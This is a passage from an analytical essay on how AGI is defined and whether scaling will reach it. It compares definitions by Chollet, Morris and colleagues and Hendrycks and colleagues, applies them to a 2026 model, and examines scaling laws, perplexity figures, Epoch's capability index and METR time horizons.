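A more serious problem with the weights is that they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits is enough to multiply a weight by about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that a suitable choice of language can make almost any agent look clever or stupid, and they called the measure entirely subjective. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects giving simpler environments more weight.

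### Definitions that compare machines with people

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles for testing AI systems, thinks that a universal scale is a mistake. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His full formula is long, but in outline, each task that the system learns to do well enough contributes

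difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose a learner driver and a self-driving system end up equally good, the learner after 20 hours of practice and the system after 20 million. By Chollet's measure the learner is far more intelligent, because the learner reached the same skill with far less practice. LeCun made the same comparison in his reply to Musk, and the user who mentioned the teenager's 17 years of training was in effect asking him to count those years along with the hours of practice.

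For Chollet, "general" means general over some range of tasks. For example, people navigate easily in two dimensions, less easily in three, and not at all in four. He wants to compare machines with people over the tasks that people can handle, and he accepts that other definitions may suit other purposes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, treats learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word.

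OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like the definition's focus on results and its use of money as a yardstick. But they point out that some intelligent activities have no clear price, and that a system creates economic value only once someone uses it. Under this definition, a legal ban on AI doctors might postpone AGI even if the system's abilities stayed the same.

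Their own proposal grades systems by performance and by generality. An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. To count as AGI at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and said that no public system had reached Competent AGI, which they thought was closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. Legg, a co-author, has therefore moved from a universal scale to one based on people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think generality also comes in degrees and propose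 five levels of it.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They break this down with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades by looking at which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. It gives them ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and they adapted tasks from human intelligence tests for each one. A total of 100% would be AGI. They published these scores for two OpenAI models:

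| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

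The total can hide serious weaknesses in individual abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should earn points towards general intelligence for being fast. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the abilities at all, because an average assumes that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. If we instead multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, a single zero makes the total zero, and GPT-5 scores 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point. They say that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

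### One model under six definitions

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company claims leading results in computer use, software engineering, science and professional work, and a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Even if these claims are all correct, the six definitions differ on whether Astra is an AGI.

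| Definition | Is Astra an AGI? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | Very probably, at five minutes | How long the judge has, and how expert the judge is |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | No answer | Nobody can compute the sum, and it has no pass mark |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Yes or no | What counts as experience |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | "Most economically valuable work" |
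| The levels of Morris and colleagues | Arguably, at the Competent level | "Most" tasks, and "learning new skills" |
| The score of Hendrycks and colleagues | Not on a strict reading | What counts as memory |

Chollet's definition leaves AGI a matter of degree, so applying it to Astra means asking whether Astra learns about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once Astra has worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game, it generally needs about as few moves as a person. That is efficient if only the moves count as experience, but Astra falls far short of people if the trillions of words in its training count too. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, takes the stricter view and says that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people after reading far less than they do. Chollet was also strict in 2019, when he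 wanted a test that assumed only the knowledge people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects and small numbers. He wrote that systems with more knowledge than this should not take it, which would exclude every language model.

OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. If this is a fair guide to what a machine without a body could do, even a perfect one would fall just short of the "most" that the charter requires. Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closing of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it never meant to include physical tasks. If those tasks are excluded, it still matters whether "outperform" includes doing the same work faster. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself,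 but faster, which an employer would probably call outperforming him, though a philosopher might not.

Morris and colleagues' levels require comparing AI with skilled adults. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends this choice because employers don't hire people at random. He notes that even the 2025 update of the paper rated AI as only Emerging. The consultancy Forrester rated Astra more highly in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Morris and colleagues say that an unambiguous rating would need a standard set of tasks, which they did not supply, so no one can settle the matter by counting the tasks AI can do. The requirement to learn new skills is also open to interpretation, since Astra can learn a new game during a session but its weights stay the same afterwards.

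Hendrycks and colleagues have published no score for Astra. A copy of their website from August 2026 still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra's score would again depend on what counts as memory. One of their sample tasks is to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation, which a system can do by saving notes to a file. But they also warn against "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength, such as the ability to process very long inputs, to cover for missing memory. Astra could in principle reach 100% if saved notes count as memory, but if they are a contortion, it may still score zero for memory storage, which would limit its total to 90%.

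Very little of this disagreement is about what Astra can do. Two people could watch it work for a month, agree on everything they saw, and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed. They argued that generality is what matters, and that the language models of the time were general because they could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough, and that a model that can do mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general in a useful sense. Agüera y Arcas still holds his view, and told Musser that a system's level of intelligence is separate from its generality. He gave the examples of pocket calculators, which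 are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

This is a consistent way to use the term, and it usefully keeps AGI separate from superintelligence. It also makes the arrival of AGI much less important. The models of 2023 did not replace most workers or do research by themselves, so anyone who dates AGI to that year can't also use the term for the event that is supposed to transform the economy.

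The claims of September 2026 were less careful. According to Musser, OpenAI said that with Astra's release AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions, and Forrester agreed that the claim sounded more like marketing than measurement. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, an expert named Johnson objects to using scores on particular tests to declare an "AGI era". She does not think the public evidence shows that Astra is an AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by.

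LeCun would drop the term. In December 2025 he said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think themselves general only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. He supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two groups. A few million billion bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can carry out at most about 2^(3 × 10^15) of these sortings, a vanishingly small share. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun then said that their disagreement was mostly about vocabulary.

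LeCun's calculation is correct, but it doesn't prove much. Almost all of those sortings are patternless lists of yes and no, which nobody would want to learn. Legg and Hutter's weighting deals with this problem, because an environment without any pattern needs a very long program and so gets almost no weight. LeCun has a good argument against unlimited generality, but someone who uses "general" to mean only the breadth of human ability can accept it, perhaps switching to "human-level". Deutsch would not accept it, because he thinks people can in principle explain anything that anyone can explain. However, his claim is about explanations, while LeCun's calculation is about recognising signals at a glance.

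### Whether choosing a definition is philosophy

Many researchers treat a definition of AGI as a choice of measure and judge it by its usefulness. Chollet says he is offering a definition of intelligence that researchers can act on, not the one true definition. Morris and colleagues modelled their levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation, which regulators and engineers use without first agreeing on what it means to understand a road.

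Critics argue that such measures contain philosophical assumptions, even if unstated. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the levels a "purportedly deflationary" account, meaning one that claims to avoid deep questions about intelligence. Johnson calls AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Bakshi argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) that a high test score is not evidence of general intelligence until we know what general intelligence requires.

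The critics are right that these definitions contain assumptions. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks but require the ability to learn new skills. Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from a theory of the human mind and weight them equally, though they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Chollet says that valuing one range of tasks over another is subjective. None of these decisions came from an experiment. Further tests of Astra won't settle whether a file of notes is a memory either, because that depends on what memory is.

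It is less clear that anyone has to answer such questions before measuring. Bakshi draws up twenty-three constraints on general intelligence, using AI research, anthropology, law and economics, with science fiction as a source of ideas. He admits that humans are his only example, which makes it hard to tell what general intelligence requires from what people merely happen to have. Although he criticizes measures, he seems to need a working definition to say what he is talking about, and he puts one together from Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's.

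*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many competing definitions and argues that researchers should stop using AGI as a goal. Abandoning the word would end some pointless arguments. But people would still want to know whether a machine can do what humans do, and they would still have to choose which tasks to include and which humans to compare it with.

### How physicists came to measure temperature

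Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. In the early seventeenth century, Italian experimenters built tubes in which a column of liquid moved as trapped air warmed or cooled. These instruments had no agreed scale, and changes in atmospheric pressure also moved the liquid. To make a scale, people needed things that are always at the same temperature. They proposed melting butter, the human body and a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory before settling on freezing and boiling water. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature required a reliable thermometer, which they did not yet have.

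They also had to choose a liquid. By the early nineteenth century, experimenters knew that mercury, alcohol and water thermometers gave different readings between freezing and boiling, even when all three were marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling and divided evenly in between. In a bath where the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read about 44 and the water one about 26. Each thermometer was an operational definition of temperature, and nobody could determine which was right by examining the bath without already knowing its temperature.

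In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer using almost no theory. He argued that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expanded differently. Air thermometers did much better, so he preferred them. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Carnot's theory of engines to define temperature without reference to any substance. In the later version of his definition, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. No one can build an ideal engine, just as no one can compute Υ, but Thomson and James Joule worked out how far a real air thermometer departs from the ideal.

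The history of thermometry offers a lot of support for treating the definition of AGI as a practical choice. People built thermometers before they had a definition of temperature, and without two centuries of crude readings, a theory would have had little to explain. Regnault improved the measurements by checking their consistency, without taking a view on what heat was. AI tests can be checked in a similar way. If a model does well on one reasoning test and badly on another that should need the same ability, at least one of the tests is faulty.

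But measuring temperature also took conceptual work. Choosing mercury over alcohol for thermometers rested on an assumption about which liquid expands evenly, which no reading could prove. In the 1760s Joseph Black pointed out that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer, so people had to separate heat from temperature, which they had treated as the same thing. "Intelligence" may need to be split in the same way. Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of learning is a good candidate, and it came from an argument about the concept rather than from a new test score.

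The various thermometers, though, disagreed by only a few degrees or a few tens of degrees, and they put most things in the same order, which was a good reason to think that there was one quantity to find. Tests of human intelligence are somewhat similar. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. Machines' scores vary much more from one ability to another. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories. There may be no single quantity in machines for a theory to discover. In that case a profile would be more accurate than any one number, and "AGI" would name a range of profiles that people had chosen for their own purposes. Google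 DeepMind seems to be moving toward profiles with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which follows up the levels of 2023 with a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

Defining AGI is partly a philosophical question, but nobody has to settle it before making forecasts. A forecaster can choose a definition, explain the choice, and revise it later.

### Moving the goalposts

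People who revise a definition can be accused of cheating. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes this accusation in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, a blog post written in September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to worry was when AI solved a major mathematical problem. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say of each new achievement that nobody ever doubted it, and then name something else that would really impress them. He thinks an honest person has to admit that the news of those weeks, sent back to 2006, would have looked like the start of a singularity.

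In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives an example from late November. Less than a week after the news of the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI is incapable of real creativity because no AI has ever thought of a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that no AI could have passed this test yet, however creative it was, because a question takes years to become that famous and AI has been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than a year.

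The usual defence is that passing a test can show that the test was poor, and chess is the best example. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1996, after it won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. He was surely right to change his mind about chess rather than conclude that Deep Blue was generally intelligent.

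A small calculation shows what the two sides are arguing about. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent. They expect a general system to pass a certain test nine times in ten, and a system that isn't general to pass one time in a hundred. If it passes, the chance that it is general rises to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 91%.

If half of all non-general systems could pass, the same result raises the chance to only about 17%. Someone who says "the test was a poor one" is replacing the one in a hundred with a much larger figure. That may be correct, but it is a factual claim, and they should have a reason for it other than disliking the result.

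Redefinition is therefore legitimate when someone can show how the system passed without the ability the test was meant to detect. This was easy to show for Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A critic who discounts the mathematical proofs needs to show something comparable, for example that the same system fails at problems that anyone who understood its proof could solve. Saying that mathematics turned out not to need general intelligence isn't enough.

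The replacement test should also be one that ordinary people pass, or else it measures something other than human breadth. Häggström's colleague proposed a test that fails this requirement, since hardly any mathematician has posed a question as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. The critic should state the new test before anyone knows the result, and accept some loss of credibility for having been wrong about the old one. Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess requires, so there was reason to trust him a little less about what poetry requires. A sceptic who has replaced several tests in a row should be less confident in the next one.

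Some demands that look like goalpost-moving are older than they appear. Deutsch's demand for a machine that chooses its own problems resembles that of Häggström's colleague, but Deutsch made his long before the proofs. Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, and then shifting to ten harder requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. But Marcus had agreed a bet about ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, ten months before that definition appeared. If Forrester means this list, Marcus returned to an earlier standard. It is still fair to ask which of the two he regards as the definition of AGI.

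People can also make the definition of AGI easier to meet. Musser writes that researchers used to redraw the line for machine intelligence after every advance so that machines still fell short, and that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase that line. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI thinks that AGI may have arrived with Astra, it should say whether it reads the charter as covering only work at a computer or has adopted an easier definition.

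## The case that steady improvement will be enough

Once someone has chosen a definition of AGI, they can ask whether current methods will meet it. People who think so usually reason from trends, in roughly these steps:

1. As developers add computing power and data, a network's prediction error falls by an amount they can calculate in advance.
2. Networks with lower error have had a wider range of abilities.
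3. Developers have added new kinds of training to pretraining, and abilities have kept growing.
4. Nobody has yet run into a ceiling.
5. Abilities will therefore probably keep growing until they cover whatever the definition of AGI requires.

This argument doesn't depend on a theory of general intelligence, so Deutsch's complaint that nobody has one does not refute it. But it holds only if the trends continue and what they measure leads to general intelligence.

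### Sutton's bitter lesson

The historical premise for this case comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power had far outperformed methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. In chess, researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used less built-in knowledge and more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. The same happened in Go and computer vision. Sutton called the lesson bitter because built-in knowledge helps at first, and researchers enjoy adding it, but it holds back progress in the long run.

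Sutton's essay is a good reason to be wary of anyone who says that scale can't work because some human insight is missing. However, he was comparing kinds of method, not claiming that every method will do everything with enough computing power, and he does not think language models are the right method. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn from what people have written instead of from their own experience, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. The history he describes supports betting on some method that scales, but it doesn't show whether that method is pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

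### How prediction error falls with scale

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, meaning the average error per token. Tokens are the pieces of text that a network predicts, and the error on each is −log *p*, as in pretraining.
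- N is the number of weights, also known as parameters. The term A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the network's limited size.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data. The term B/D^β is the extra error that comes from having seen only so much text.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next.
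- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers chose to fit their results. The larger the exponents α and β, the faster the error falls.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

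L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so lowering the loss from 1.94 to 1.81 takes about a hundred times as much computation. That raises the probability the model gives the right token, on (geometric) average, from about 14% to about 16%. A further hundredfold increase in computation would lower the loss by only another 0.06.

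These constants turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered most of the original data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Its own fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

| | Constants of 2022 | Refitted constants of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.94 | 1.97 |
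| Loss at ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Improvement | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Distance left to the floor, E | 0.12 | 0.07 |

One way to check the refit is to use each formula to calculate the best way to spend Chinchilla's computing budget. With the 2022 constants, the lowest loss comes from about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which doesn't match the model DeepMind built. The refitted constants give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla, whose size DeepMind had chosen with the help of two other methods. The refit is therefore probably right, and it makes scaling look somewhat less rewarding, because the gain is smaller and less remains to be gained afterwards.

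The general form of the scaling law has held up better than its constants. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes scaling laws as highly predictive "at least for a limited extrapolation range", but also notes cases where simple ones break down.

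### From lower error to wider ability

The argument is weakest in moving from loss to ability, because no law connects a given loss to a given ability. The loss is an average, so it doesn't show where the network has improved. On a page about factoring 8,633, for instance, most of the words can be predicted from ordinary English, and only a few digits test arithmetic. Suppose the whole fall of 0.12 in the first calculation came from one token in fifty. The loss on those tokens would fall by 6, which is enough to raise the probability of the right answer from 1 in 500 to about 4 in 5. If the same improvement were spread evenly over all the tokens, a user might not notice it.

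Abilities can also appear suddenly even when the underlying improvement is smooth. If a task has ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right half the time will succeed in about one attempt in a thousand. At 80% per step it will succeed in about one in nine, and at 95% in about six in ten. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps researchers had reported came from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind. To predict a jump, a forecaster would still need to know what the steps are and how reliably a larger model will perform each one, and nobody knows this for tasks like running a company or devising a new theory.

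OpenAI had mixed success when it tried to predict GPT-4's abilities from those of smaller models. It correctly predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But on a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, while GPT-4 did very well.

### What OpenAI's perplexity figures add

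Outsiders knew little about the loss of the leading companies' models until OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) dates the publication to 22 November 2026. He measured log-perplexity, another name for the loss, in base models, which have been through pretraining only. The test material was a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The numbers are lower than Chinchilla's partly because code is more predictable than general text.

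In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki matches the figures with abilities. The second column shows each figure as the average probability of the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step working |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
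| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities, which he can't name |

Lower loss and greater ability have clearly gone together at OpenAI. But Pachocki matched them after the fact, and he acknowledges that nobody could have been sure beforehand that these abilities would appear at these loss values. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki expects the next window to bring "further transformative capabilities", but he can't say which ones, so we can't tell from his forecast whether they will include the abilities that current models lack.

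The curve's shape also supports the argument less than its direction does. As thezvi reads the graph, the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply during 2026. Yet models improved enormously during the flat period. In 2025 alone, leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over a hundred fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, say that such gains came largely from reinforcement learning for reasoning rather than from bigger training runs. Pachocki lists as a limit of his measure that working for longer greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. So in those years the evidence favoured the claim that new kinds of training extend progress over the claim that falling loss drives it.

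Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a worry that the graph does not correct for this. If a model's total error on a piece of code is 300, dividing the code into 330 tokens gives a loss of 0.91 per token, while dividing it into 300 gives 1.00, although the model has predicted the code equally well. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden real progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from the measurement, though thezvi doubts this. OpenAI has also released far more models than it has pretrained. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that most of them are modifications of one another, so several new products can share a base model and its perplexity.

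Microsoft has since used OpenAI's test set and the same tokens, which allows a direct comparison. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If perplexity measures most of what matters, the two companies should be able to turn these networks into finished systems of similar ability. A large difference between the finished systems would have to come from later training, or from abilities that a test on code does not detect. Researchers at Google DeepMind have objected that low perplexity does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

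Pachocki attributes the steep fall of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to help from AI systems. He does not say what the research discovered. It may have been the kind of accumulated engineering that the sufficiency claim allows, or it may have included an idea that people would call a new principle if they knew about it.

### Epoch's index of capabilities

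Loss says little about ability, so many forecasters look at trends in ability itself. Individual benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend over many years; Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones are often saturated within two years of release. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many of them. It assigns a difficulty *d* and a slope *s* to each benchmark and a capability *c* to each model, choosing the values so that

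expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that the models obtained. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 14 points better should score about 80%, and one 28 points better about 94%. Because many models have taken several benchmarks, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

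Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, so the trend had held for two years. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year over the same period, though developers may also have put less effort into them. In an earlier analysis, Epoch found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning.

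Someone who had extended the earlier trend line in 2023 would have underestimated later progress. That is encouraging for people who think AGI is near, but it also means that part of the current trend came from a change of method, so further work on the same methods may not continue it. There are signs that progress is speeding up further inside the companies. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, examined how much AI now helps with AI research there. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

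Points on the index are not a natural unit like metres, and no number of them amounts to AGI. The index also covers only what benchmarks test. If no benchmark tests whether a model can learn to drive in 20 hours, scores could keep rising for years while models remain just as unable to do it.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. Researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve of the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Marcus recounts in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes on one of the longer tasks, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies.

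Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview the following month and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for the series as a whole. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven and a half doublings, which would take less than two years at the faster rate and more than four at the slower one.

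The required success rate matters even more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes when METR first tested it, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If a curve through those two points kept the same shape, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR did not measure the 99% horizon, and the real figure may be quite different, but employers often need a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%.

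METR itself is cautious about the longest horizons. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few failures to locate the upper limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote in a post that Lee quotes. In a progress report, METR (2026) called even its expanded set of tasks "now nearly saturated". METR also warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new estimates, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Part of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may therefore be noise.

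Other objections concern the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin says he thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He points to differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task automatically, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also criticises METR for basing its human times on a small, unrepresentative group. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job. They are less convincing as reasons to ignore the trend, because a model that can write a payment system can do more than one that can only write a short function, even if the setting is artificial.

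Data from inside the companies give a better idea of how benchmark estimates differ from performance on real work. Using figures the companies released, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer. Some gap is expected, because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

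A fixed gap of 33 times would equal only about five doublings, or 15 months of progress at METR's fast rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle internally grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers may have started giving their systems harder work. But if the gap keeps growing, the doubling time on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to the doubling time for work in general.

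### Extending a trend without a theory

Engineers have often extended trends successfully without a theory of why they held. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted from a handful of data points that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He later revised this to every two years, and that trend lasted for decades. A related trend in processor speed did not continue. In 1994 Intel sold a Pentium processor that ran at 100 million cycles a second, and ten years later a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion. At that rate, processors would have reached about 144 billion by 2014. The fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 4 or 5 billion, because engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank, and faster chips would have overheated.

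In 2004 both lines looked equally dependable on a graph, but people who knew about heat had a reason to expect one of them to bend. The equivalent for AI is to look at what scaling depends on. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3 times. Together, these multiply "effective" computing power roughly tenfold a year. They add that the gains in efficiency come much more from many small changes than from breakthroughs, which supports the claim that steady improvement will be enough.

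Money is the clearest limit. If a company spends $1 billion on a training run and multiplies that amount by 2.5 every year, a run will cost nearly $100 billion after five years and about $9.5 trillion after ten, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. That growth has to slow within a decade unless AI makes the world economy much larger.

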